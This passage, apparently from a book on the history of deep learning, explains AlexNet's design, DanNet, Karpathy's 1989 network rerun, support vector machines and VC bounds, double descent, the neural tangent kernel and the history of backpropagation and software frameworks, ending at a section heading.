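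AlexNet has 60 million parameters. The convolutional layers hold only about 2.3 million of these because they reuse their weights across the picture, and the last three layers hold the rest. LeCun had described a similar seven-layer network in 1998 with 60,000 parameters, so AlexNet had a thousand times as many parameters but only one more layer.

Krizhevsky and colleagues considered their most important design choice to be the rectified unit, which replaces negative values with zero. Many earlier networks used a function called tanh, which flattens as the input grows. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so a change in the weights hardly affects the output and the network learns slowly. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25 per cent six times faster than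 one with tanh units.

The other main difficulty was memorisation, since the network had about 50 parameters for every training picture. The designers dealt with this partly by data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures. They stored each picture at 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random pieces of 224 by 224. Each piece can take roughly 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions and can also be mirrored, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every picture. They also varied the colours slightly, because an object is still the same object in a different light.

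They combined this with dropout, a technique that Hinton's group had recently introduced. During training, each unit in two of the large layers has a 50 per cent chance of being switched off for each picture. A unit therefore cannot rely on particular other units and has to learn something useful in many combinations. During testing, all the units are on, but the program halves their outputs. This approximates averaging the predictions of a huge number of different networks.

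The training rule was a slightly longer version of the one in the single-parameter example, where *w* is a weight:

*v* = 0.9 × old *v* − 0.0005 × step size × old *w* − step size × slope

new *w* = old *w* + *v*

The training method combined momentum, which keeps each weight moving in the direction of its recent steps, with weight decay, which shrinks each weight a little at every step. Engineers usually add weight decay to discourage memorisation, and it tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on the training examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it also lowered the error on those examples, but they did not explain why. They lowered the step size by hand whenever progress stopped.

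The paper includes several ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution. A network with half as many detectors in most of its convolutional layers, small enough for one GPU, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher. Removing a step that damps a unit when neighbouring units are strongly active also raised the error by 1.2 points. That step imitates the way real neurons inhibit one another, but the designers chose its four constants by testing different values. Combining signals from overlapping patches of the picture, which earlier networks kept separate, lowered the error by 0.3 points. Removing any of the middle layers raised the top-1 error, which allows only one guess, by about 2 points. The designers gave no such figure for dropout, but said that the network memorised far too much without it.

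The three measured gains in top-5 error add up to 2.7 points, which is small next to AlexNet's lead. On the 2010 test pictures, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0 per cent, and the best published result from anyone else was 25.7 per cent. The winning entry in 2012 averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million pictures then in ImageNet, but the lead did not depend on these extra resources. A single network trained only on the contest's pictures had an error of 18.2 per cent, still eight points ahead of the runner-up. Most of the advantage apparently came from training a very large convolutional network at all, with enough precautions to stop it from memorising the training pictures.

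The designers had sensible reasons for many of their choices, especially the rectified units, but no theory that predicted how much any of them would help. They also left out the pretraining method that came from the Boltzmann machine, partly for simplicity, so the most direct contribution from physics played no part in the result.

### DanNet got there first

Some of AlexNet's ideas were less necessary than they look, because another convolutional network had already won contests without them. Hsu writes that Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland built that network, DanNet, which ran on GPUs and won four image-recognition contests in 2011.

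After entering a contest to recognise traffic signs, Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland averaged 25 networks and misclassified 0.54 per cent of the test signs, about half the human error rate. Their networks used tanh units and no pretraining. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), a history by Schmidhuber, who was one of those colleagues, classes AlexNet as a variant of the Swiss design. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who built AlexNet, cite the Swiss work and call their own layout somewhat similar, but Krizhevsky had written his own GPU code for an earlier project.

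DanNet hardly affected mainstream computer vision. Hsu attributes this to its smaller datasets. The traffic-sign set had about 27,000 training pictures, which the program reduced to 48 by 48 pixels. Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Cireşan and colleagues also trained networks on about 939,000 pictures of handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 categories. They cut the error on that task from 10.0 to 6.5 per cent.

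The kind of picture probably mattered more, because vision researchers wanted to recognise ordinary objects in ordinary photographs and regarded collections of digits and tiny images as toys. Jitendra Malik, one of the sceptics, told Hinton that only results on the field's own real-world datasets would convince vision researchers. ImageNet supplied such photographs, along with a public score that sceptics could not attribute to the choice of test.

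### Rerunning an experiment from 1989

Comparing AlexNet with its rivals cannot show how much of the progress in the decades before it came from better methods and how much from more data. In 2022 Karpathy tried to distinguish the two effects on a small scale. He rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989, then changed its methods and its data separately.

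The original network had about 9,760 parameters and trained on 7,291 pictures of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation of the time, compared with about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original data are apparently lost, so he used MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, shrinking the pictures to the same size and picking the same number at random. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His version made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, and the original made 102.

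| Version of the network | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods and amount of data | 82 |
| + a modern measure of error | 87 |
| + a modern training rule | 72 |
| + copies shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| + dropout and rectified units | 32 |
| 1989 methods, about seven times the data | 54 |
| All the modern methods and seven times the data | 24 |

Modern methods reduced the mistakes by about 60 per cent, while seven times the data reduced them by about a third. But more than half of the improvement from modern methods came from shifting the digits, which is a way of making more data. Shifting relies on the obvious fact that a 4 is still a 4 if it moves slightly to the left, rather than on a theory.

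The ideas also required more computing. Shifted copies and dropout make training harder, so Karpathy increased the number of passes through the data from 23 to 80. Training took almost four times as long, which would have been nearly twelve days on the 1989 workstation. Karpathy also already knew which methods to try, whereas someone in 1989 would have had to discover them, at three days or more per attempt.

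The experiment is only a rough guide. Karpathy compared the versions on the same 2,007 digits, so small changes, such as the rise from 82 to 87, could well be luck. Reading digits is also much easier than recognising a thousand kinds of object, and several later inventions help only in much bigger networks. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would soon have reached a limit without a bigger computer.

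### Does the credit belong to infrastructure?

Karpathy argues that AlexNet's design and training method would have looked very familiar to LeCun in 1989. He is therefore inclined to give the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to those who built image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. In his view, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the "final assembly", and there was no single great moment of discovery. LeCun (2019) makes a similar but milder claim in *Deep Learning Hardware*, that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

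The steam engine similarly depended on infrastructure. Watt had trouble getting his improved engine to work because steam leaked between the piston and the cylinder. John Wilkinson solved the problem with a technique he had developed for boring cannon.

Karpathy's argument explains well why the breakthrough came in 2012 and not earlier. LeCun had the right kind of network in the 1990s, but no chip then could have trained one with 60 million parameters, and collecting enough pictures would have been very expensive. By the test of the missing input, a lack of data and computing power held AlexNet back, and people with other purposes in mind supplied much of both.

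Infrastructure is a much weaker explanation for why AlexNet beat the other teams. Five of them entered the 2012 contest with the same training pictures, and their error rates ranged from 26.2 to 34.5 per cent. They could have bought the same graphics cards. A team from the University of Amsterdam had even used a GPU to train a support vector machine for the 2011 contest. But this infrastructure helped neural networks far more than any other method.

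The 2013 results are further evidence that the choice of method mattered. As convolutional networks took over the contest, Oxford's error on the same dataset fell in one year from 27.0 to 15.2 per cent, and Amsterdam's from 29.6 to 14.3. Nine teams did better than AlexNet had in 2012. Chips cannot have improved enough in a year to explain this. The teams had learned from AlexNet that a large convolutional network was worth building, and they found it fairly easy to copy one.

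Russakovsky and colleagues also separated the effect of more data from the effect of better methods in a related contest, in which programs had to find every object in a picture. The Amsterdam team's 2013 system scored 22.6 out of 100 on average, and the same system scored 26.3 when trained on the larger 2014 training set. The team's improved 2014 system scored 32.0 on the same data. More data therefore added 3.7 points, and a year of better methods added 5.7.

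Karpathy seems to be right that AlexNet contained no great theoretical discovery, but he gives too little credit to its makers, who made a bet that most experts thought was bad. Hsu relates that Sutskever believed neural networks would keep improving as they got more data, and persuaded Krizhevsky to try one on ImageNet. He was right, but this was a hunch, not a prediction from any theory. Giving more of the credit to infrastructure would not make AlexNet science-led either, because although physics and computer science went into every chip, no one learned from them that a convolutional network would win.

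Researchers could not explain AlexNet's success even after seeing the result. When Krizhevsky presented it in Florence in October 2012, vision researchers in the audience wondered whether the success would extend to other tasks and whether other groups could repeat it. They also asked why anyone should trust the training procedure, which only takes steps that reduce the error from wherever it starts and might get stuck at a poor solution. Nobody had a theory that could settle these doubts, but most of the researchers stopped worrying within a year or two, after training more networks themselves.

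## Why did statistical learning theory and kernel methods lose their lead?

The support vector machines that AlexNet beat in 2012 were better understood than neural networks, including on the points that its audience in Florence doubted. Their training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and statistical learning theory connects their errors on training examples with their errors on new ones. Understanding AI describes a Princeton course in 2008 in which neural networks seemed to be a backwater that many researchers had left for more elegant methods.

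### Support vector machines and the kernel trick

A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes. If each example consists of two measurements, it can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and the simplest rule is a straight line with one class on each side. When one such line exists, many usually do. The support vector machine picks the line with the widest margin, the empty strip between the line and the nearest points. Those points, called the support vectors, are the only ones that determine where the line goes. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to classes that no line can separate without mistakes.

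Rosenblatt's single unit could not detect when exactly one of two inputs was on, because no straight line separates those cases from the others. But if "on" is coded as 1 and "off" as −1, the product of the two inputs is −1 when exactly one is on and 1 otherwise, so a threshold at zero separates the classes. Adding features like this product allows a flat boundary to separate classes that would need a curved boundary in the original inputs.

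Unfortunately, the number of possible features soon becomes enormous. A picture of a digit 28 pixels square has 784 pixels, and there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to multiply nine of them together. The kernel trick gets the benefit of these features without calculating them. Take two examples, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and give each of them three features: the first input squared, √2 times the product of the inputs, and the second input squared. The examples become (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1). Multiplying the matching features and adding the results gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The original inputs give the same answer more quickly:

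(1 × 3 + 2 × 1)² = 5² = 25

A function that takes this kind of shortcut is a kernel, and it works as a measure of how similar two examples are. For products of nine pixels, the program raises the sum to the ninth power instead of squaring it. Finding the widest margin requires only these similarities, and so does classifying a new example *x*:

score = Σ *a*ᵢ *y*ᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) + *b*

Here *K* is the kernel, the *x*ᵢ are the support vectors, *y*ᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of *x*ᵢ, and training finds the weights *a*ᵢ and the constant *b*. The sign of the score gives the predicted class.

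Vladimir Vapnik invented a widest-margin method in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. *Data Mining History* (Guyon, 2016) describes how the method was combined with a kernel at Bell Labs, where Guyon shared an office with Vapnik. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to program Vapnik's method in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. The straight-line version did fairly well, and Vapnik suggested adding products of features. Guyon proposed using a kernel instead, as an older algorithm did. Vapnik resisted at first because the inventors of that algorithm had belonged to a competing team at his institute in the 1960s, but Boser tried the kernel anyway and it worked.

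So even support vector machines owed something to trial and error, although both of their main ingredients came from earlier mathematical work. Weston's tutorial presents them as a development of statistical learning theory. LeCun, who worked on the same corridor, disagrees. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he says that the theory does not naturally lead to support vector machines, and that they just happen to be simple enough for the theory to give specific results about them.

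### What the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound guarantees

According to *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013), Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the foundations of the theory in 1968. They wanted to know when a low error on training examples is good evidence of a low error on new ones. Their answer depends on how flexible the whole family of available rules is.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the family's flexibility. It is the largest number of points that, in at least one arrangement, the family can split into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can do this for three points at the corners of a triangle, but for no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For flat boundaries in *d*-dimensional space, it is *d* + 1.

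Suppose a family has VC dimension *h* and there are *n* training examples, with *n* larger than *h*. In one common form of the bound, the following holds for every rule in the family at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √{[*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / *n*}

The guarantee requires the training examples and the new ones to be independent random draws from the same source. It assumes nothing else about the source, so it holds equally for photographs and medical records.

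For a flat boundary on 256-pixel pictures, *h* is 257. With the 7,291 digits that LeCun's group used in 1989 and a confidence of 95 per cent, the second term is about 0.42, so a rule that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on 42 per cent of new digits. With 1.2 million examples the term falls below 0.05, which is a useful guarantee.

AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million pictures. A large network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. When the VC dimension, *h*, is larger than the number of training examples, *n*, this form of the bound no longer applies, and the general version has a second term of about 1.2. It guarantees only that the error is below 120 per cent, which is true of any classifier because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

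Such a bound is an upper limit that covers the worst rule in the family and the most difficult source of data. Real photographs may be much easier to learn from, and training may avoid the bad rules, so the bound is not a prediction that the network will fail.

Support vector machines are less free of this problem than their reputation suggests. With a narrow kernel, which counts only very close examples as similar, they can fit any training set perfectly. In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun recalls that Vapnik nevertheless thought they offered a clear way to control flexibility, through the width of the kernel and the number of support vectors. Vapnik worried that neural networks had nothing as good. LeCun told FastML's readers that the bounds for support vector machines are useless in practice too, and that sensible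 people choose between models by testing them on examples kept out of training. If so, people using the method that theory favoured also relied on trial and error for the important task of choosing a model.

### Why kernels appealed, and what held them back

The more practical attraction was reliability. The error of a support vector machine is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of its weights, so any downhill path leads to the lowest error. Two people who train on the same data with the same settings therefore get the same result. Hinton's lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* lists this repeatability among the method's advantages, along with better theory and less need for expertise. Krizhevsky, by contrast, needed about a year to adjust the neural network AlexNet.

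The main limitation of kernel methods is that the user chooses the kernel before training starts. Hinton points out that a support vector machine learns only one layer of weights, on top of features that never change. LeCun calls the method "glorified template matching", because it stores training examples and compares each new input with them. A kernel that compares pictures pixel by pixel gives a low similarity score to two pictures of the same dog if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A convolutional network can learn features that detect the dog in either position.

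On handwritten digits this made surprisingly little difference. In the best MNIST results listed in slides by LeCun (2007), a support vector machine misclassified 0.8 per cent of the test digits and a convolutional network 0.6 per cent when both trained on slightly distorted copies of the digits. Digits are small, centred and alike, so comparing new ones with stored examples works well. LeCun says the gap was much larger for harder tasks such as finding faces. He had a stake in the comparison because he invented convolutional networks, but the 2012 ImageNet results support his claim.

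Kernel methods also scale poorly with the amount of data. Training generally requires the similarity between every pair of examples, so doubling the examples quadruples the work. 1.2 million pictures form about 720 billion pairs, and storing their similarities would take nearly three terabytes, about a thousand times the memory of one of AlexNet's graphics cards. Approximations can reduce the work and storage, but they usually make the results less accurate. A neural network trains on a few examples at a time, so a pass through twice as much data takes only twice as long.

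The ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 avoided the computation that elaborate kernels require by fitting flat boundaries to hand-designed features. The 2012 contest was therefore mainly between hand-designed and learned features. Theory had made fitting the boundary, the last step of the older systems, reliable, but it was little help in choosing the features.

### Two bets from 1995

At Bell Labs, Larry Jackel ran the department where Vapnik, LeCun, Guyon and Boser all worked. Researchers at the lab knew at the time that they were betting on different approaches, and two of them put a bet in writing. Hinton shows the document in his lecture and reads out its terms.

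Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with clear conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks trained with backpropagation did well on large datasets. Vapnik bet they would not, but he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind. Each bet was for a dinner.

Jackel lost the first bet because nobody had such a theory in 2000. Vapnik lost the second. LeCun says that one of the Bell Labs systems based on convolutional networks was reading 10 to 20 per cent of all American cheques in the late 1990s, and that banks were still using the technology in the following decade.

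Jackel and Vapnik both assumed that understanding and use would go together. Jackel expected the networks to work and to be explained soon, while Vapnik expected people to give up on a method that nobody could explain. Hinton concludes that the real obstacle was practical, because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. His explanation fits the ImageNet story well, though it comes from someone who spent those years defending neural networks.

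### Networks that memorise and still generalise

After AlexNet, some theorists hoped that training might make networks less flexible than their huge number of parameters suggested. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took 50,000 small pictures in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck. The labels no longer had any relation to the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorizing them.

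Several kinds of network learned the random labels perfectly, but they classified only about 10 per cent of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing. One of these networks, which had about 1.6 million parameters, classified 89 per cent of new pictures correctly after training on the true labels. Its accuracy was still 86 per cent when the researchers trained it without weight decay or altered copies of the pictures, so these precautions helped but were not the main reason it generalised.

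This is a serious problem for the VC bound. Both experiments used the same family of networks and the same number of examples, and both reached zero training error, so the bound has the same value for each. Yet one network was right on most new pictures and the other was useless. An explanation has to involve something else, such as the data or the particular solution that training found. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery*, Zhang said the finding called for a better account of generalization.

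A second set of experiments showed that enlarging a model past the point where it starts memorising can reduce its error on new examples, whereas textbooks had taught that the error rises from there. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019), reported that the error first fell as models grew, then peaked when they had barely enough parameters to fit every training example, and then fell again, often below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent. In one test on 10,000 handwritten digits, with a model close to a kernel method, the peak came at about 10,000 features.

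A toy example reproduces the peak and the second fall. Suppose the right answer is always the sum of two inputs, and a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The only training example has inputs 1 and 1, and the answer is 2. Weights of 2 and 0 fit it, and so do 5 and −3. Training that starts with both weights at zero changes them equally and stops at 1 and 1, the correct weights.

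A second example has inputs 1 and 1.1. Its answer should be 2.1, but it is mislabeled as 2.3. Only the weights −1 and 3 fit both examples. For new inputs of 2 and 1, the model then predicts 1 instead of 3, so an error of 0.2 in one label has caused an error of 2 in the prediction.

Finally, the model gets a third weight, for an input that is 1 in the second example and 0 everywhere else. Many sets of weights now fit both examples, and training that starts with all weights at zero settles on about 0.99, 1.01 and 0.20. The third weight accounts for the mistake, and the prediction for the new inputs is 2.99.

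Extra parameters are harmless here because training tends to produce small weights, even though nothing forbids large ones. It is less certain how far this explanation applies to deep networks, but they show the same pattern. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found it in image-recognition networks and transformers, most clearly when some training labels were wrong. The error could also fall, rise and fall again during training. In some cases, more training data made a model worse by moving it closer to the peak, as the second example does in the toy model.

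### The neural tangent kernel

Kernels came back in 2018 as a way of analysing neural networks. The idea is easiest to see in the one-parameter network, which multiplies its input by *w*. The first training step, on the input 2, raised *w* by 0.8. This raised the prediction for that input by 1.6, and it also raised the prediction for an input of 1, which the network had not trained on, by 0.8.

Training on one example thus changes the prediction for another, and the neural tangent kernel measures how strongly the two are linked. For inputs *x* and *x*′ it is:

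*K*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ (slope of the prediction for *x*) × (slope of the prediction for *x*′)

where the sum runs over all the parameters. In the small network, the slope is the input itself, so *K*(2, 2) = 4 and *K*(2, 1) = 2. This is why the first prediction moved twice as far as the second.

In an ordinary network, the slopes change as the parameters change, so the kernel changes too. Arthur Jacot and his colleagues showed that the kernel stays fixed if the layers are infinitely wide and the starting parameters follow certain statistical rules. This is because, with so many parameters, each one hardly has to change to alter the predictions a great deal. Training such a network is exactly equivalent to training a kernel method.

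About six years after AlexNet's win, theorists proved that training such a network reaches the lowest possible error, which answered one of the questions from Florence. Quanta Magazine explains that this happens because the error forms a simple bowl when seen as a function of the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

The equivalence is weakest in feature learning, where deep learning seems to be strongest. The neural tangent kernel depends on the network's layout and not on the training data, so it is a fixed measure of similarity and has the limitation that Hinton and LeCun saw in support vector machines. Real networks have finite width, and their parameters can change a lot as they learn features. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the exact kernel for a convolutional design. On the kind of small pictures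 that Zhang's group had used, the kernel was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding finite network, even when that network lacked some of its usual refinements. The kernel's accuracy was impressive for a kernel method, but it didn't capture everything that makes the real network better.

Belkin's group found that ordinary kernel methods, like neural networks, can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new examples. If so, part of the mystery of why this happens is not specific to neural networks, and Belkin thinks theorists can also use kernels to study it in a simpler setting.

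### Did theory mislead the field?

LeCun held this view well before AlexNet. In a 2007 talk, *Who is Afraid of Non-Convex Loss Functions?*, he said "convexivitis" was widespread among his colleagues, who valued a bowl-shaped error function for its own sake even when it limited what a model could do. He has also said that papers on convolutional networks had great trouble getting into one leading machine-learning conference until about 2007, and into the main vision conferences until about 2013. LeCun had a stake in the dispute, but his account agrees with the Princeton lecture.

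The theorems were correct, but they did not imply that large networks would fail. Anyone who drew that conclusion had mistaken the lack of a guarantee for evidence against the method. Hinton suggests that people also applied the theory to the wrong sort of problem. In much of statistics, the data are noisy and have a fairly simple structure, so the main danger is mistaking noise for a pattern. Pictures and speech contain little noise but a huge amount of structure, and the hard part is representing that structure. The VC bound addresses the danger of fitting noise but helps little with representing complex structure.

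Looser theoretical reasoning favored deep networks. LeCun (2008), in *EndtoEnd Learning*, argued that kernel methods would not be enough for perception, since many layers can compute most complicated functions more efficiently than one or two. He had put a similar argument to Vapnik at Bell Labs. It was a good reason to expect depth to matter, but it did not show how much data a deep network would need or how accurate it would be.

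Neural networks probably lost some researchers and some years of progress because the field preferred provable methods. They are unlikely to have lost a whole decade, because LeCun himself says his networks were respectable but not great on the small vision datasets of the time. It was reasonable in 2005 to choose a support vector machine for a few thousand pictures, but it was a mistake to expect the methods to rank the same way with a million pictures.

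### Whether the old theory was enough after all

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) thinks that theorists gave up on existing theory too quickly. He argues that fitting random labels, double descent and the success of oversized models all occur in much simpler methods, and that long-established theory can explain them. He thinks theorists were wrong to judge a family of models by all the functions it could represent, because a model can be extremely flexible and still have a mild bias toward simple solutions.

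One of the bounds he relies on replaces the VC dimension with the length of a description. If it takes *C* bits to write down the trained network, in a code that the user fixed before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √{[*C* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2*n*}

Storing AlexNet's 60 million parameters at 32 bits each takes 1.92 billion bits. With 1.2 million pictures, that makes the second term about 23, which is too large to be useful. If someone could compress a network of that size to 100,000 bits without changing its predictions, the term would be 0.17.

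A network that had memorised random labels could not be compressed like this. Random labels from 1,000 categories for 1.2 million pictures contain about 12 million bits, which puts the second term at about 1.9. Unlike the VC bound, this bound can therefore distinguish the two networks in Zhang's experiment. Researchers have since calculated informative bounds of this type even for language models with billions of parameters.

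Wilson argues convincingly that deep learning does not contradict statistical learning theory, but his argument is less complete as an explanation. The user can calculate the bound only after training and compressing the network, and the theorem does not explain why training on real pictures should produce a compressible network. Wilson accepts that neural networks are unusual in some respects, especially in how they learn features.

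The disagreement continues. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), including Jacot, argue that networks generalise better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain. They want a theory of the training process, which they call learning mechanics, with kernel methods among the simple cases they would build it from.

The two sides partly want different things. Jackel's bet required conditions and bounds, and Wilson has a fair case that an answer on those terms now exists, though it came a quarter of a century too late for Jackel to win. Simon and colleagues want to calculate what a network will learn before anyone trains it. They describe current understanding as primitive by that standard, and add that theory still plays little part in how people build networks day to day.

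## How much did software and automatic differentiation contribute?

Every training step uses a mathematical algorithm, backpropagation, to calculate the gradient, even if theory plays little part in how people design networks. Developers now rarely think about backpropagation because they write a program that computes the error, and free software calculates the gradient for them. The general technique, automatic differentiation, works on almost any numerical program, not just neural networks.

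### How one backward pass finds every slope

A computer evaluates a formula as a series of simple operations, and calculus gives the slope of each one. Automatic differentiation combines these into the slopes of the whole formula. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, use this example:

*y* = ln(*x*₁) + *x*₁*x*₂ − sin(*x*₂)

Suppose *x*₁ is 2 and *x*₂ is 5. The program first runs forwards and stores each result:

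- *a* = ln(*x*₁) = 0.693
- *b* = *x*₁*x*₂ = 10
- *c* = sin(*x*₂) = −0.959
- *y* = *a* + *b* − *c* = 11.652

It then goes through the list in reverse. Since *y* is *a* + *b* − *c*, the slopes of *y* for *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 1 and −1. Next come the inputs. A small change in *x*₂ changes *c* by cos(5), or 0.284, times as much, so this route contributes −0.284 to the slope for *x*₂. The product *b* contributes 5 to the slope for *x*₁ and 2 to the slope for *x*₂. Finally, the logarithm has a slope of 1/2, which goes to *x*₁. The totals are:

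slope for *x*₁ = 5 + 0.5 = 5.5

slope for *x*₂ = 2 − 0.284 = 1.716

As a check, raising *x*₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises *y* by about 0.055, which is 5.5 times 0.01.

The backward pass visits each operation once, however many inputs there are. Each multiplication in the forward pass leads to at most two in the backward pass, as *b* did, so finding the value and all the slopes takes at most three times as many multiplications as finding the value alone. For programs in general, Baydin and colleagues give an upper limit of six times the computation needed to evaluate the function, and say two or three times is typical.

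The obvious alternative to the backward pass is to nudge each input separately and see how the result changes, which takes an extra evaluation for every input. Baydin and colleagues timed both methods on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. As the number of variables rose from 8 to 50, nudging went from taking 7 times as long as evaluating the formula to taking 29 times as long, while the backward pass stayed at about twice as long. If computing a gradient with the backward pass takes as long as three runs of the network, nudging AlexNet's 60 million parameters one by one would have been about 20 million times slower, and its few days of training would have taken roughly 300,000 years.

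Backpropagation is this method with a network's error as *y* and its weights as the inputs. It takes little computation because training minimises a single number; a calculation with many outputs would need a backward pass for each one. But the method uses a lot of memory, because the program must store intermediate results until the backward pass uses them, unless it recomputes them.

### A method that many fields discovered

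The chain rule for combining slopes dates to Leibniz in 1676. Researchers in several fields, who rarely read one another's work, developed ways to use it efficiently on long calculations. In 1960 Henry Kelley published a precursor of backpropagation in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket along the best path. Schmidhuber notes that the control methods of the 1960s passed slopes back from each stage to the one before and did not handle links that skip a stage.

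*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) describes many of the later discoveries of reverse mode. Chemical engineers used the method in the 1960s to model industrial processes. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in a Copenhagen park in 1970, when he wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. He did not promote it as a way to find gradients with little computation, and few people noticed. Bernt Speelpenning came to it in 1980 through work on compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, and wrote the first software that applied it automatically. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient took much more computation than the function itself.

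Paul Werbos found backpropagation while trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* quotes his account of trying to get it accepted at Harvard in the early 1970s. His committee first wanted him to prove some theorems, then told him the idea was too trivial for a doctorate. He approached Marvin Minsky, who objected that everybody knew a neuron's output was either 0 or 1, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists. Werbos earned his doctorate in 1974 by applying the method to a model of nationalism.

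David Rumelhart, a psychologist, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 by extending a learning rule for single-layer networks. Hinton told him that it would not work, partly because it would get stuck at poor solutions, and spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines instead. When those proved too slow, Hinton programmed backpropagation over a weekend. In his first test, the network's weights did not have the structure he expected, and he nearly dismissed the method again before he noticed that the error was zero.

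*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation famous. Its four references include nothing by Linnainmaa or Werbos and nothing from control theory. Machine learning and automatic differentiation remained separate fields for decades. In *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014), Baydin and Pearlmutter wrote that machine-learning practitioners still made little use of the available automatic differentiation tools.

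Backpropagation is science-led in the sense that anyone can derive it from calculus and prove how much computation it needs before running it. But neural-network researchers did not get it from the people who had already published it. So many people found it independently that the mathematics was probably within reach of anyone who needed it. Neural-network researchers had lacked a reason to use smooth units, and the standard biological model of the neuron discouraged their use. The proof also covers only the computation needed to find the gradient. Hinton doubted in 1982 that following the gradient would lead to a good network, and people settled that question by experiment.

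### What each framework made cheap

Without automatic differentiation, a researcher with a new design had to work out its derivatives by hand and program them, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Deep learning frameworks are software libraries that automate this work and run the calculations on fast chips.

| Framework | Year | What it made cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| SN, later Lush | 1988 | Building and training networks in a general programming language |
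| Torch | 2002 | Assembling learning programs from reusable parts |
| Theano | 2008 | Turning formulas into fast code for GPUs |
| Caffe | 2014 | Reusing image-recognition networks |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | Training on large and varied collections of machines |
| PyTorch | 2017 | Trying out and debugging unusual designs |
| JAX | 2018 | Finding the slopes of ordinary numerical Python code |

Léon Bottou and LeCun wrote SN, which LeCun's group used for the 1989 digit-reading network. Theano, from the University of Montreal, rearranged a user's formula to run efficiently, then translated it into code for an ordinary processor or a GPU, according to *A detailed comparative study of open source deep learning frameworks* (2019).

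Theano, Caffe and TensorFlow required users to describe the whole calculation in advance as a fixed graph of operations. The software could then optimise the graph, but loops were awkward to write and mistakes were hard to trace. PyTorch runs each line of a normal Python program immediately and records the operations, much like the list of *a*, *b* and *c* above. It then works backwards through this record to calculate the slopes. A user can therefore print any intermediate value, or change the network from one example to the next.

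Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) write in *PyTorch* that they would give up 10 per cent of the speed for a much simpler tool, but not 100 per cent. In their tests on six networks, PyTorch was always within 17 per cent of the fastest framework. They say this is because the frameworks leave most of the arithmetic to the same libraries for Nvidia's chips. PyTorch's main advantage was that it was easier to use, and within two years of its release 296 papers submitted to a single machine-learning conference mentioned it. Paszke and colleagues say it succeeded by combining earlier work, including automatic differentiation and Python's free scientific software.

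It is hard to measure how much these tools sped up research. They were not essential to the 2012 breakthrough, since Krizhevsky wrote AlexNet's GPU code himself. They probably mattered more afterwards, because they let many people who could not have written such code test a new design in an afternoon. This helps trial and error more than theory, although theorists also use them for their experiments.

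Sharing code and trained models also made networks easier to copy. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) released the code for *Caffe* under an open licence, together with a collection of reference models. Another laboratory can download a trained network's weights and adapt the network to its own task without repeating the original training. Shared code also contains details that a paper leaves out, like those Karpathy had to guess for the 1989 network. People can copy a network this way without knowing why it works, so a successful design can spread long before anyone explains it.

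### The hardware lottery

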